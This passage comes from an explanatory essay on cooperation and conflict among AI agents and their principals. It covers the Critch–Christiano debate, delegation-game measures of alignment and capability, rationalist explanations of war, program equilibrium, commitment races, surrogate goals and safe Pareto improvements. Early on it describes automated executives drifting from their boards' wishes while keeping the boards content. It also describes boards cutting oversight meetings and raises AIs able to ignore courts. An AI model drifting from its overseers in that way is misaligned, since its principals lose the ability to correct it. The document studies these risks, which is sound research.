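Christiano replied in the comments on the post that the machines in the story were simply misaligned. An aligned company would automate and trade just as fast, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food and oxygen. If the company were heading for disaster, an aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the board. The systems in the story knew they could have done something much better for their principals, so he thought misalignment was clearly to blame.

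Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control step by step. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to keep their meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement to do so, and antitrust law may even hinder one.

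He also objected to treating alignment as all-or-nothing. A system that is right 99.99% of the time will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million decisions. Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he still considered a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants a clear case of misalignment. He did agree that an aligned system does not necessarily bargain successfully.

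Christiano is right about the Production Web story, since Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives came from tuning for productive business practices and conflicted with humanity's long-term survival. The story is therefore a poor example of perfectly aligned agents producing a bad outcome. The point about a million decisions is also weaker than it looks, because most errors are not fatal and people can correct many of them.

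The example of the disappearing board meetings is harder to dismiss. It has the same structure as the sale by post, since each board gains by cutting its meetings whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer that everyone kept theirs. Here a horizontal failure causes a vertical one, so it is risky to assume that alignment is solved and only then ask about cooperation. Competition may determine how much people are willing to sacrifice for alignment. Christiano drew a different lesson from the same trade-off, which was that boards will give up less alignment if research reduces the sacrifice needed to maintain it. Critch conceded that this would make cutting corners less tempting.

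### An old human problem

Christiano also thought coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination among people. He therefore expected more from improving existing human institutions than from specialised research on how AI systems learn to interact. Critch held that AI made the problem different in kind, or connected it to extinction risk in a distinctive way. He also believed technical work could improve human institutions.

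Other commenters developed the optimistic view. One suggested that anyone with an aligned but uncooperative AI could ask it to design a cooperative one. Another pointed out that few parties would have to agree. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that an unregulated race could kill them along with everyone else. Governments that had so far avoided a nuclear war would have every reason to make a deal.

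This is a good reason to expect aligned AI to prevent some conflicts, particularly those that start with a mistake. An honest adviser can correct a leader who underestimates how much damage a war would do. But the passengers in the two cars are not making a mistake. They may know the whole payoff table, and more advice will not help until somebody can bind the cars to a deal. Each adviser also works for one side, and an adviser that can find a settlement the other side will accept can probably also find a credible threat. The commenter who put his hopes in governments acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't.

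Companies and governments racing to build powerful AI also have to coordinate before they have its help. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change deployed AI systems within days, whereas organisations often need months to change, and laws and social norms may take years. The courts and regulators that people rely on to settle ordinary conflicts could therefore fall behind. But fast agents can also negotiate quickly, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

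The argument does not assume that the problem is new, so pointing out that it is old does not refute the argument. The problem's age does make the conclusion less alarming, because people have found ways to live with conflicting interests and often avoid the worst outcomes. It also suggests where to look for remedies, such as contracts, courts and treaties.

### How likely conflict is, and why alignment still matters

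A person can accept all four premises and still expect AI agents to get along well most of the time. The payoffs that trap the cars may be rare, or people may usually install the toll before much harm is done. During the discussion, Critch put the chance at 10% or more that, this century, two or more cultures would race each other into giving up control of their technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about 3% to a single system taking over the world. These figures are his own judgement in 2021 and don't follow from the premises.

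Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what researchers should work on. Critch argued that one more careful researcher would do more good studying bargaining and mutual governance than studying alignment. Christiano thought this undervalued alignment, which he believed was enough to prevent the Production Web disaster, though not every danger from AI. Critch later said that he mainly wanted people to work on both. In his post, he had already said that giving agents strong preferences against human extinction and reducing competitive pressure were complementary, and arguably both necessary.

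The toll shows one reason why. It changes which road is better for the passenger, so it works only if the cars respond to that change. Suppose the engineers have trained both cars to choose roads only by speed and comfort, ignoring money. Both cars then take the motorway, as they did before the toll, and each passenger gets 3.

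## Measuring control and cooperation separately

Any of four faults could explain the crowded motorway. The two cars may have different goals from their passengers, or they may be poor at achieving them. The cars' goals may also conflict with each other, or the cars may have no way to arrange to take different routes. At the AI conference IJCAI in 2024, Sourbut and colleagues presented a model that measures each fault separately.

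In this model, called a delegation game, each principal hands every decision to one agent, and the agents then play a game with one another. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent and each principal, and an agent's payoff may differ from its principal's. The measures of alignment compare lists of payoffs, so they depend only on what the parties want, while the measures of capability depend on how well the agents play.

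The aim is to explain the principals' welfare regret, which is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they got. In the car example, a car gets 3 if both take the motorway, 6 if it is alone there, 2 if it is alone on the beachfront and 0 if both take the beachfront. The best average is 4, when the cars take different routes. Two loyal cars on the motorway average 3, so their passengers have a welfare regret of 1.

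### One agent and its principal

It takes some care to compare an agent's payoffs with its principal's, because the size of the numbers means nothing on its own. If an engineer multiplied all of a car's payoffs by ten and added five, the car would still make exactly the same choices, even between gambles. Sourbut and colleagues therefore convert every list of payoffs to a standard form. In their experiments they subtract the list's mean from each payoff and divide the results by their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Individual alignment is then

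$$\mathrm{IA}_i = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat v_i - v_i\rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the agent's converted list, $\hat v_i$ is its principal's, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The distance is 0 when the two have the same preferences and 2 when they have opposite ones, so the score runs from 1 down to 0. Unrelated preferences score about 0.29, not 0.5.

The cars in the last section had exactly the same preferences as their passengers, so each has an individual alignment score of 1. In the original version of the example, the passengers have payoffs of their own. The first passenger gets 4 from having the beachfront alone, 3 from having the motorway alone, 2 from a shared motorway and 3 from a shared beachfront. The first car still prefers the motorway, and its score is only 0.24. The second passenger's payoffs are much closer to the second car's, and that pair scores 0.90.

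Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own payoffs, whatever they are. Given what the other agents do, it is

$$\mathrm{IC}_i=\frac{\text{payoff obtained}-\text{worst payoff available}}{\text{best payoff available}-\text{worst payoff available}}$$

If the other car is on the motorway, the best available payoff is 3 and the worst is 2. A car that joins it there gets 3 and scores 1, while a car that chooses by coin toss gets 2.5 on average and scores 0.5. A disloyal agent can also score 1 if it is very good at achieving the wrong goal.

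The pair cooperates best when the cars split up, but under this formula the car on the beachfront would then score 0 for individual capability, because it gets 2 when it could switch and get 3. Sourbut and colleagues avoid this problem in their worked example by taking individual capability to describe how an agent plays when it acts alone. Both cars then score 1, because each would take the motorway on its own.

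A principal may reasonably accept some misalignment in exchange for competence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) studies this choice for a single principal who is unsure of an agent's values and competence. Competence can outweigh misaligned values on particular tasks, but a principal should hand over every kind of decision only to an agent whose values are nearly identical to their own.

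### How far the agents' aims agree

Collective alignment measures how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that cares about everyone's total payoff:

$$\mathrm{CA}=1-\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu - v_i\rVert$$

Here $m_i$ is the Euclidean norm of agent $i$'s payoffs after subtracting their mean, so an agent with more at stake gets more weight. The imaginary agent's list, $\mu$, is the sum of all the agents' mean-subtracted payoffs divided by the sum of the $m_i$. Agents with identical preferences score 1, and two agents in pure conflict score 0.

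For the cars, each list has a mean of 2.75. Subtracting it gives these figures:

| | First car | Second car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both on the motorway** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Only the first car on the motorway** | 3.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| **Only the second car on the motorway** | −0.75 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| **Both on the beachfront** | −2.75 | −2.75 | −2.75 |

The squared figures in each car's column add up to 18.75, so its norm is about 4.33. Each car's figures differ from the average only in the two outcomes where the cars split up, by 2 in each, so the distance is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Dividing this by the norm gives a normalized distance of about 0.65 for both cars, and collective alignment is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

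The exact number depends on how the modeller measures distance. Sourbut and colleagues get one third in their worked example because they use only the largest difference between two lists. The number also depends on outcomes that nobody expects. Suppose a landslide risk lowers the payoff from sharing the beachfront from 0 to −20. Both cars still prefer the motorway whatever the other does, and the passengers still lose 1 on average. Yet collective alignment jumps from 0.35 to 0.86, because both cars now strongly want to avoid an outcome that neither would have chosen anyway.

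Sourbut and colleagues count such outcomes on purpose. They argue that how a game turns out does not change how far the players' preferences agree, and that giving more weight to likely outcomes would mix alignment with capability. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it also means that a high score is weak evidence that the agents will cooperate.

Collective alignment does limit the gap between the best average payoff and an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. For the cars, the ideal is 6 each, which is impossible because they can't both be alone on the motorway. The toll described earlier gives the two cars identical payoffs and so raises collective alignment to 1. The gap disappears only because the ideal falls from 6 to 4, since the best average was already 4 without the toll.

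### How well the agents work together

Collective capability measures how much of the available gain the agents actually secure. If $w$ is their average payoff, a score of CC means that

$$w \;\ge\; w_\varepsilon+\mathrm{CC}\,(w_\star-w_0)$$

The best possible average is $w_\star$, and the average in the worst Nash equilibrium is $w_0$. The floor, $w_\varepsilon$, is the lowest average that the agents can reach when each plays as well as its individual capability implies. If the agents are individually perfect, the floor equals $w_0$.

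For the cars, the only equilibrium gives an average of 3 and the best average is 4. If both take the motorway, their average is 3 + 0 × (4 − 3) = 3, so their collective capability is 0. If they split up, their average is 3 + 1 × (4 − 3) = 4, so their collective capability is 1. The formula gives the same result whether they split up by using messages, a binding contract or a habit of taking turns.

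The toll shows why the model includes collective capability as well as collective alignment. Cars that cannot communicate may still average only 3.2, the worst equilibrium of the new game. In that case, their collective alignment is perfect but their collective capability is 0.

The definition adapts an idea from economics and computer science, the price of anarchy, which compares the best outcome for a group with its worst equilibrium. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a simulated market in which language models bid for queries. It computes a typical equilibrium for each market and then an adversarial one, in which each bidder chooses the response that most reduces total welfare while giving up at most 5% of its own best surplus. Bidding below true value reduces welfare only when bidders lower their bids by different amounts,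 which can send queries to the wrong model.

A collective capability score measures the whole group, so a low score does not show which agent is at fault. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) scores individuals instead. It places one agent with many different partners, in many settings where the agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain.

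### Perfect scores and bad outcomes

The four measures can occur in any combination, and principals can do very badly when only some of the scores are high.

As mentioned earlier, perfect control does not prevent an almost total loss of welfare. The proof of this result, Lemma 2, uses a prisoner's dilemma with extreme payoffs. Suppose two players get 0.99 each if both cooperate and 0.01 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes its best choice, so both defect. Each principal then gets 0.98 less than if both had cooperated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shrinking the 0.01 margins brings the loss as close to total as one likes.

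Lemma 4, the matching result for agents with almost identical aims, relies on a game called the traveller's dilemma. In a common version, an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner names a value from $2 to $100. If the values match, both owners receive that amount. If they differ, the owner who named the lower value receives that value plus $2, and the other receives the lower value minus $2.

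Both owners would be happy with $100 each. But if one names $100, the other gets $101 by naming $99. The first then does better with $98, and the undercutting continues until both name $2, which is the only equilibrium. Their payoffs never differ by more than $4, so collective alignment is about 0.92. Yet each owner loses $98, almost the full range of possible payoffs, which runs from $0 to $101. If the airline allowed higher values and kept the same bonus, both the alignment score and the share of welfare lost would move closer to 1.

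### Cooperation that favours the wrong passenger

If individual alignment and both kinds of capability are instead perfect, Proposition 3 guarantees that the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would help one principal without hurting another. It does not guarantee the best average result for the principals.

The reason is that an agent can share its principal's preferences exactly without conveying how strong they are. Suppose the first passenger is on the way to hospital, so every payoff counts double for them. Being alone on the motorway is now worth 12 to the first passenger, and being alone on the beachfront 4. The second passenger's payoffs are still 6 and 2. The first car still uses its old payoffs, but it remains perfectly aligned because doubling every payoff does not change any choice between outcomes.

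Two ways of splitting up are equally good for the cars, each worth an average of 4 on their own scale. For the passengers, sending the first car down the motorway gives an average of 7, and sending the second gives an average of 5. If perfectly cooperative cars choose the second arrangement, the passengers lose an average of 2, even though nothing has been wasted. To avoid this, the agents must either give each principal the right weight or have identical preferences, so that there is nothing to trade off.

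The right weights are hard to set because numbers inside two different machines have no natural common scale. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that the weights might in practice come from the principals' instructions or from the exchange rates between goods, but note that neither is necessarily fair. A rich passenger who could pay more for the motorway would get it more often, even if the other passenger needed it more.

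### Reading the main theorem

Theorem 1 combines these faults in one upper limit on the principals' welfare regret:

$$\hat w_\star-\hat w\;\le\;\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)\;+\;r^\ast\Big[(w_0-w_\varepsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\Big]\;+\;R$$

The left side is the regret, with hats marking the principals' welfare rather than the agents'. The sum on the right adds up each agent's misalignment with its principal, weighted by $\hat m_i$, which measures how much that principal has at stake. There are $n$ principals, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how the modeller measures distance and equals 1 for the Euclidean norm.

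The terms in square brackets measure the agents' own failures. The difference $w_0-w_\varepsilon$ is the damage individual mistakes can do, and $(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)$ is the gain the agents miss by not working together. The factor $r^\ast$ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' scale. The remainder, $R$, covers cases like the hospital trip, where agents give principals the wrong weights. It can be zero if the ratio between an agent's scale and its principal's is the same for every pair, or if all agents have identical preferences.

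For two loyal cars that share the motorway, every term is zero except the missed cooperation, which is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1. This equals the passengers' regret. In the hospital example, the cars cooperate perfectly, so only the remainder is left, which is 2.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With the original passengers, whose cars score 0.24 and 0.90 on individual alignment, the best average is 5 and a shared motorway gives 2.5, so the regret is 2.5. The theorem's limit is about 4.3, but even the worst outcome in the table has a regret of only 3.5, so the theorem rules out no outcomes when alignment is this poor.

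Small individual mistakes can matter more than their place in the formula suggests. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any level of error, however small, there is a game in which perfect players reach the ideal outcome but players with that level of error can end up close to the worst one. In many other games, near-perfect play stays close to a true equilibrium and the damage is limited.

### What the simulations add

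Sourbut and colleagues generated random games to see what happens in typical ones. They varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step created 25 games with about ten outcomes each. They then recorded the principals' average welfare across the outcomes that agents with those scores might reach.

Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Further runs, with up to about 1,000 outcomes and the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, showed the same overall pattern, although the theorem's limit became looser as the games grew.

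Part of this pattern follows from the simulation's design. It kept only outcomes whose welfare for the agents was above the floor set by their capabilities, so raising collective capability automatically removed the worst outcomes. The runs check the mathematics and show the rough size of the effects, but they didn't involve any machines learning or making choices. They also covered only outcomes without randomised choices, because no available program could find all the outcomes with randomised choices in larger games.

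A separate experiment tested whether an observer could estimate the four measures from a limited sample of outcomes and payoffs. Across 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. The observer can estimate alignment just by comparing how the parties value the sampled outcomes, but estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, which agents with fixed abilities may never show.

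Sourbut and colleagues got around this by assuming that no payoff is negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. These assumptions give upper limits on capability. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest average welfare observed when the agents act together, divided by the highest. For example, if two cars sometimes share the motorway and sometimes split up, and their observed average welfare ranges from 3 to 4, the limit is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Their actual collective capability is 0 if they can guarantee nothing better than 3.

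Tests of real language models have also begun to separate general capability from the ability to work together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same model on a task lasting 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the stronger o3 achieved 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16, but even a strong relationship could go undetected in a sample that small.

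### Beyond one agent per passenger

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) drops the assumption of one agent for each principal. It considers a supervising agent that divides a job among specialised agents that know things it does not. Agency loss is the gap between the result the supervisor intended and the one it gets. This is close to welfare regret for a single principal, but several agents may have contributed to it.

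*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) studies the reverse arrangement, with several principals and one AI system. Each principal offers the model incentives, and an algorithm adjusts them over many rounds. In the long run, each principal does as well on average as it would have with the best fixed incentive, given what the others offered. This guarantee is limited, because the principals might all do better with a different combination of incentives. Similarly, a passenger on the crowded motorway would have done worse on the beachfront, yet both passengers could have averaged 4.

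Delegation games also consist of a single round of choices. Repeated trips fit the model only if each car chooses a complete plan in advance, covering every possible history. Each car has 32 such plans for two trips and more than two million for three, so the payoff table soon becomes too large to fill in. The average also leaves out people who live beside the motorway.

Finally, the principals in the model do not act. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) lets them choose only how they describe their wishes to their agents. A principal does best by being honest exactly when its agent already takes the best action for it among those that some description could make the agent take. The passengers of the two loyal cars therefore gain nothing by lying, but being honest does not clear the motorway.

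Restricting an agent can give its user a reason to lie to it. Suppose an advertiser values an ad slot at $100 in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. If the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best bid is $50. A cautious agent that bids only 40% of the value the advertiser reports would bid $40. The advertiser can get the agent to bid $50 by telling it that the slot is worth $125.

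Dube proves that this problem is general. If a restriction pulls an honest principal's agent away from its best action while leaving that action within reach, honesty is not the best policy. When Dube imposed a similar limit on language models from five providers, honest reports led to a lower payoff than was available for every model, and exaggerating recovered the difference. Dube adds that finding the right exaggeration may be hard in practice.

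## Why loyal agents may fight when a settlement exists

A fight usually destroys some of what the parties are fighting over. If they could agree in advance on the division the fight would produce, both would avoid that loss. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why leaders who understand this go to war anyway.

He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

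In general, suppose A would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as fractions of the prize. Both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p-c_A \;<\; x \;<\; p+c_B$$

This interval is the bargaining range. It exists whenever fighting causes losses, provided that the sides don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize as finely as they like. So neither the hope of gain on both sides nor the lack of a world government to stop them is enough to explain a war. Something must also have kept them from reaching a settlement inside the range.

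Fearon sets aside wars that start because leaders are irrational, or because leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Loyal AI agents wouldn't prevent the second kind of war, since an agent loyal to such a leader would help fight it. Fearon asks why sides that take all the losses into account still fight, and the same question applies to loyal agents whose principals would both rather have settled.

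Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The essay comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between advanced AI systems. It argues that, except in a few implausible cases, rational agents fight conflicts that leave everyone worse off only if they have private information, can't make binding promises or fail to coordinate.

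### Private information

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, and only A knows which. B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A strong A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight, and a weak A expects 40 − 10 = 30, so these are the lowest offers they would accept.

| B offers A | If A is strong | If A is weak | B's average |
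|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | Peace, B keeps 30 | Peace, B keeps 30 | 30 |
| **30** | War, B expects 10 | Peace, B keeps 70 | 40 |

A loyal agent of B therefore offers 30 and accepts an even chance of war, because no other offer does better. An offer of 50 would still be too low for a strong A and would give a weak A 20 more than necessary. An offer below 30 would always lead to a fight, which is worth 30 to B on average.

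When war comes, A expects to get 70 and B expects 10. A settlement giving A 80 and B 20 would have left each 10 better off. B's agent missed that settlement without making a mistake or disobeying B, because any offer high enough to satisfy a strong A would also have overpaid a weak one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off. B does better by gambling on an offer of 30 whenever the chance that A is weak is above one third, even if A is probably strong. But if a fight cost each side more than 20, B would do better with an offer that A would always accept. Deadlier weapons could therefore make this kind of war rarer, though any war that broke out would be worse.

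A can't prevent the war by announcing that it is strong. A weak A would make the same announcement, because it would get 70 instead of 30 if B believed it, so B has no reason to believe the announcement. Fearon finds the same in a similar model, where announcements that require no sacrifice generally leave the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914, Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Mobilising troops is more convincing than a warning, because a state that didn't intend to fight would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

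Sometimes a strong side would rather hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and had planned its attack around them. It might have won concessions by showing the Russians how good its chances were, but a state that reveals its plans may do worse if war comes.

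If A could prove its strength, the war in the example would not happen. A strong A would prove it and get 70. B would take the absence of proof as a sign of weakness and offer 30, which a weak A would accept. B's average would rise from 40 to 50. A would gain nothing, because B makes the final offer and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. B might therefore have to reward proof, for instance by promising A 75 if it proves its strength.

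Highly capable AIs might be much better than people at proving such things. Clifton suggests that an AI could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, copies of the two AIs could inspect each other and report only what the bargain required. An AI could also disclose its strength on condition that the other side committed to a deal and promised not to exploit what it learned. Agents that can both disclose and commit in this way always have a peaceful equilibrium.

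Some obstacles would remain. B has to know that the copy is genuine, and A's chance of winning may depend on factories and weapons that a copy of its software doesn't reveal. Clifton adds that running simulations that take a lot of computing power may be the only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight. Building systems that others can inspect may also take time, which is a disadvantage in a race.

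Disclosure doesn't always lead to peace, either. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims in 1939, which made it less willing to accommodate him. After a few years of a long civil war, each side usually knows the other's abilities well, yet both go on fighting.

### Promises that would not last

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fail to settle if one of them would later break the agreement. Powell shows how this can happen when power shifts quickly. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.4 this year and will be 0.8 from next year on. The prize is something lasting, such as territory, and holding it for just this year is worth very little. If B fights now, it expects 60 − 10 = 50. If B waits, A will accept nothing below 70 next year, which leaves B with at most 30.

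A would like to promise B 60 for good. A would then get 40 and B 60, compared with the 30 and 50 they expect from a war this year. But A could get 70 by fighting next year, so it would have no reason to keep the promise. B foresees this and attacks now. With these numbers, B attacks whenever A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides together lose 20 by fighting. If A's power grew slowly, A could give B enough of the benefits along the way to keep the peace.

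*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state builds it. An aligned AI that told its government the truth about the coming shift in power would not remove that risk, and might even make the case for attacking immediately clearer.

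Courts can hold companies to their contracts, but they can't reliably do the same for states, or for an AI powerful enough to ignore their rulings. Software may offer another way to enforce agreements. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium, in which each player hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

In the sale by post, where Rowan and Celine were each better off not sending what they had promised, Rowan could submit a program that sends the money if Celine's program is identical to it and keeps it otherwise. If Celine submits the same program for the bike, both send and each gets 1. If she submits a different program that keeps the bike, Rowan's program keeps the money and she gets 0. Neither gains by switching alone, so honest trade is now a Nash equilibrium, even though they trade only once and have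 no court to enforce the deal.

This program is fragile because a single extra space in Celine's version would end the trade. More forgiving tests are possible, but they still have to predict what the other program will do. That is much harder when the other agent is a large neural network instead of a few lines of code. Each side must also know that the program it has read is the one that will act.

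Clifton describes another method, a "value handshake", in which two AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If A and B handed their forces to such a successor this year, A could not break its promise next year. But AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design a trustworthy successor. Until then, they might be little better than people at keeping the peace.

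### Stakes that cannot be shared

Some prizes, such as a holy site or a throne, seem impossible to divide. If A must have all or none, no share lies inside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war.

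Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.4. A lottery that gives A the whole prize with the same probability is worth 40 to A and 60 to B, while war is worth 30 and 50, so both prefer the lottery. But if A loses the lottery, it has a reason to fight, because accepting the result gives it nothing and it expects 30 from fighting.

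AI systems that could bind themselves to the result would solve this problem. They might also accept arrangements that human politics rules out. The Franco-Prussian war began with a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and Fearon remarks that alternating kings would have violated too many conventions to be workable domestically. But loyal agents wouldn't necessarily be more flexible, since their principals might share the same conventions.

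### Racing to commit

Even if both sides can make binding promises, they may promise incompatible things. Suppose A and B each have an even chance in a fight over the 100, so that fighting is worth 40 to each. Either side can bind itself in advance to fight unless it gets 59. If only one does so, the other accepts 41, which is slightly better than fighting. If neither does, assume they split the prize equally. If both do, their demands add up to 118, so they fight.

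| | B binds itself | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 40, 40 | 59, 41 |
| **A waits** | 41, 59 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of Chicken. By binding itself, A gains 9 if B waits and loses 1 if B also binds itself. So A does best to bind itself unless it is at least 90% sure that B will. If B reasons in the same way, they fight, even though both could see every number in the table and could have kept a promise to split the prize.

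A commitment works best if the other side learns of it before making its own, so each side has a reason to hurry. Either side may therefore commit before learning what the other considers fair or whether the other has already committed. Researchers call this a commitment race. Greater speed doesn't help, because both sides can use it to commit sooner.

Making AIs more credible or more open is not enough either. Clifton argues that agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to, however good they are at proving things. Small improvements in credibility could even increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make threats more often. An agent could instead make its commitment conditional, for instance by demanding 59 unless the other side has also committed, in which case both return to bargaining. The second round could fail in the same way,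 so the agents might add more rounds, each giving them another chance to settle.

*Program equilibrium* has the same weakness. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that, under results of this kind, players with suitable commitments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee alone. In the prize example, they could sustain an equal split or a split that gives A 59, so the two sides might submit programs that accept only different splits.

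### Surrogate goals

If some threats will be carried out anyway, people could try to make them less harmful. A surrogate goal is something harmless that a principal tells an agent to care about, so that others will threaten it instead of what the principal really values. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, credit the idea to a 2017 proposal by Baumann.

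In their example, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and would cost her the same to carry out. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

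This doesn't make Alice worse off, whereas a commitment never to give in to threats would. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him, as he would to pay her to leave him alone. But Alice has no particular reason to switch to the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats. But if Alice didn't notice the surrogate goal and made a real threat, his agent would then respond differently from how he would have wanted.

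The agent must respond to both kinds of threat the same way, which may be hard for a language model that can infer that burning the money does Bob no harm. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the model's instructions. Another was to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples).

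A third method split the task into three separate requests. In the first, the model checked whether a message contained a surrogate threat, and in the second, it rewrote that threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it made a decision based only on the rewritten message, which didn't show that the original threat was harmless. The fourth method added training for the rewriting step.

Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both did far better than simple instructions. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. One of the side effects the researchers checked for was the model trying to stop people from burning money when nobody was making a threat. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2026, so newer models may follow simple instructions better.

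These tests cover only how the threatened agent responds. Alice must also believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money, which is hard to prove for the same reasons that strength is.

### Making every outcome better

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. The parties need some shared idea of what would happen otherwise to agree on an ordinary Pareto improvement. They may not have one in Chicken, where each driver may expect to drive straight on while the other swerves. Both would then reject a coin toss over who has to swerve. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by making every possible outcome at least as good for both, while keeping the strategic situation the same.

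Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the second driver has an extra option, to concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, whatever the first does. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But it produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and the drivers can share that total if they can make binding payments.

They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of acting directly. They then reveal their papers at the same time and do what the agreement prescribes for that combination.

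| First driver, second driver | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare, dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| **Dare, swerve** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| **Swerve, dare** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| **Swerve, swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

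Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. As with the self-driving cars, rescaling payoffs like this doesn't change anyone's choices, so each driver should write down what they would have done in the original game. Neither has to admit what that was or agree with the other about it. Whatever they choose, neither is worse off than before.

The drivers may still collide, but less often, and the agreement does not make them less stubborn. It also assumes that they will treat the two games as equivalent, which is reasonable for an agent that consistently maximises its expected payoff but less certain for a person or a language model that is much less deterred by a payoff of −2 than by one of −9. Finally, there may be several safe improvements that divide the gains differently, and the drivers could quarrel over which to adopt.

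Such agreements do not exist in every game. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common, and larger, than earlier methods did. If the players can also make contracts with an outside party that depend on the outcome, the agreements exist in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes a related approach, in which programs that would have clashed renegotiate to an outcome better for both. All these methods require the parties to be able to make binding commitments, an ability they would need to develop before a crisis.

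### Conflict that no principal would endorse

Asking its principal first might seem a simpler way for an aligned agent to avoid a disastrous fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this idea in its analysis of unendorsed conflict, which is conflict that results from decisions none of the principals would approve after proper reflection. The definition excludes wars that the principals really want, which work on their agents would not prevent.

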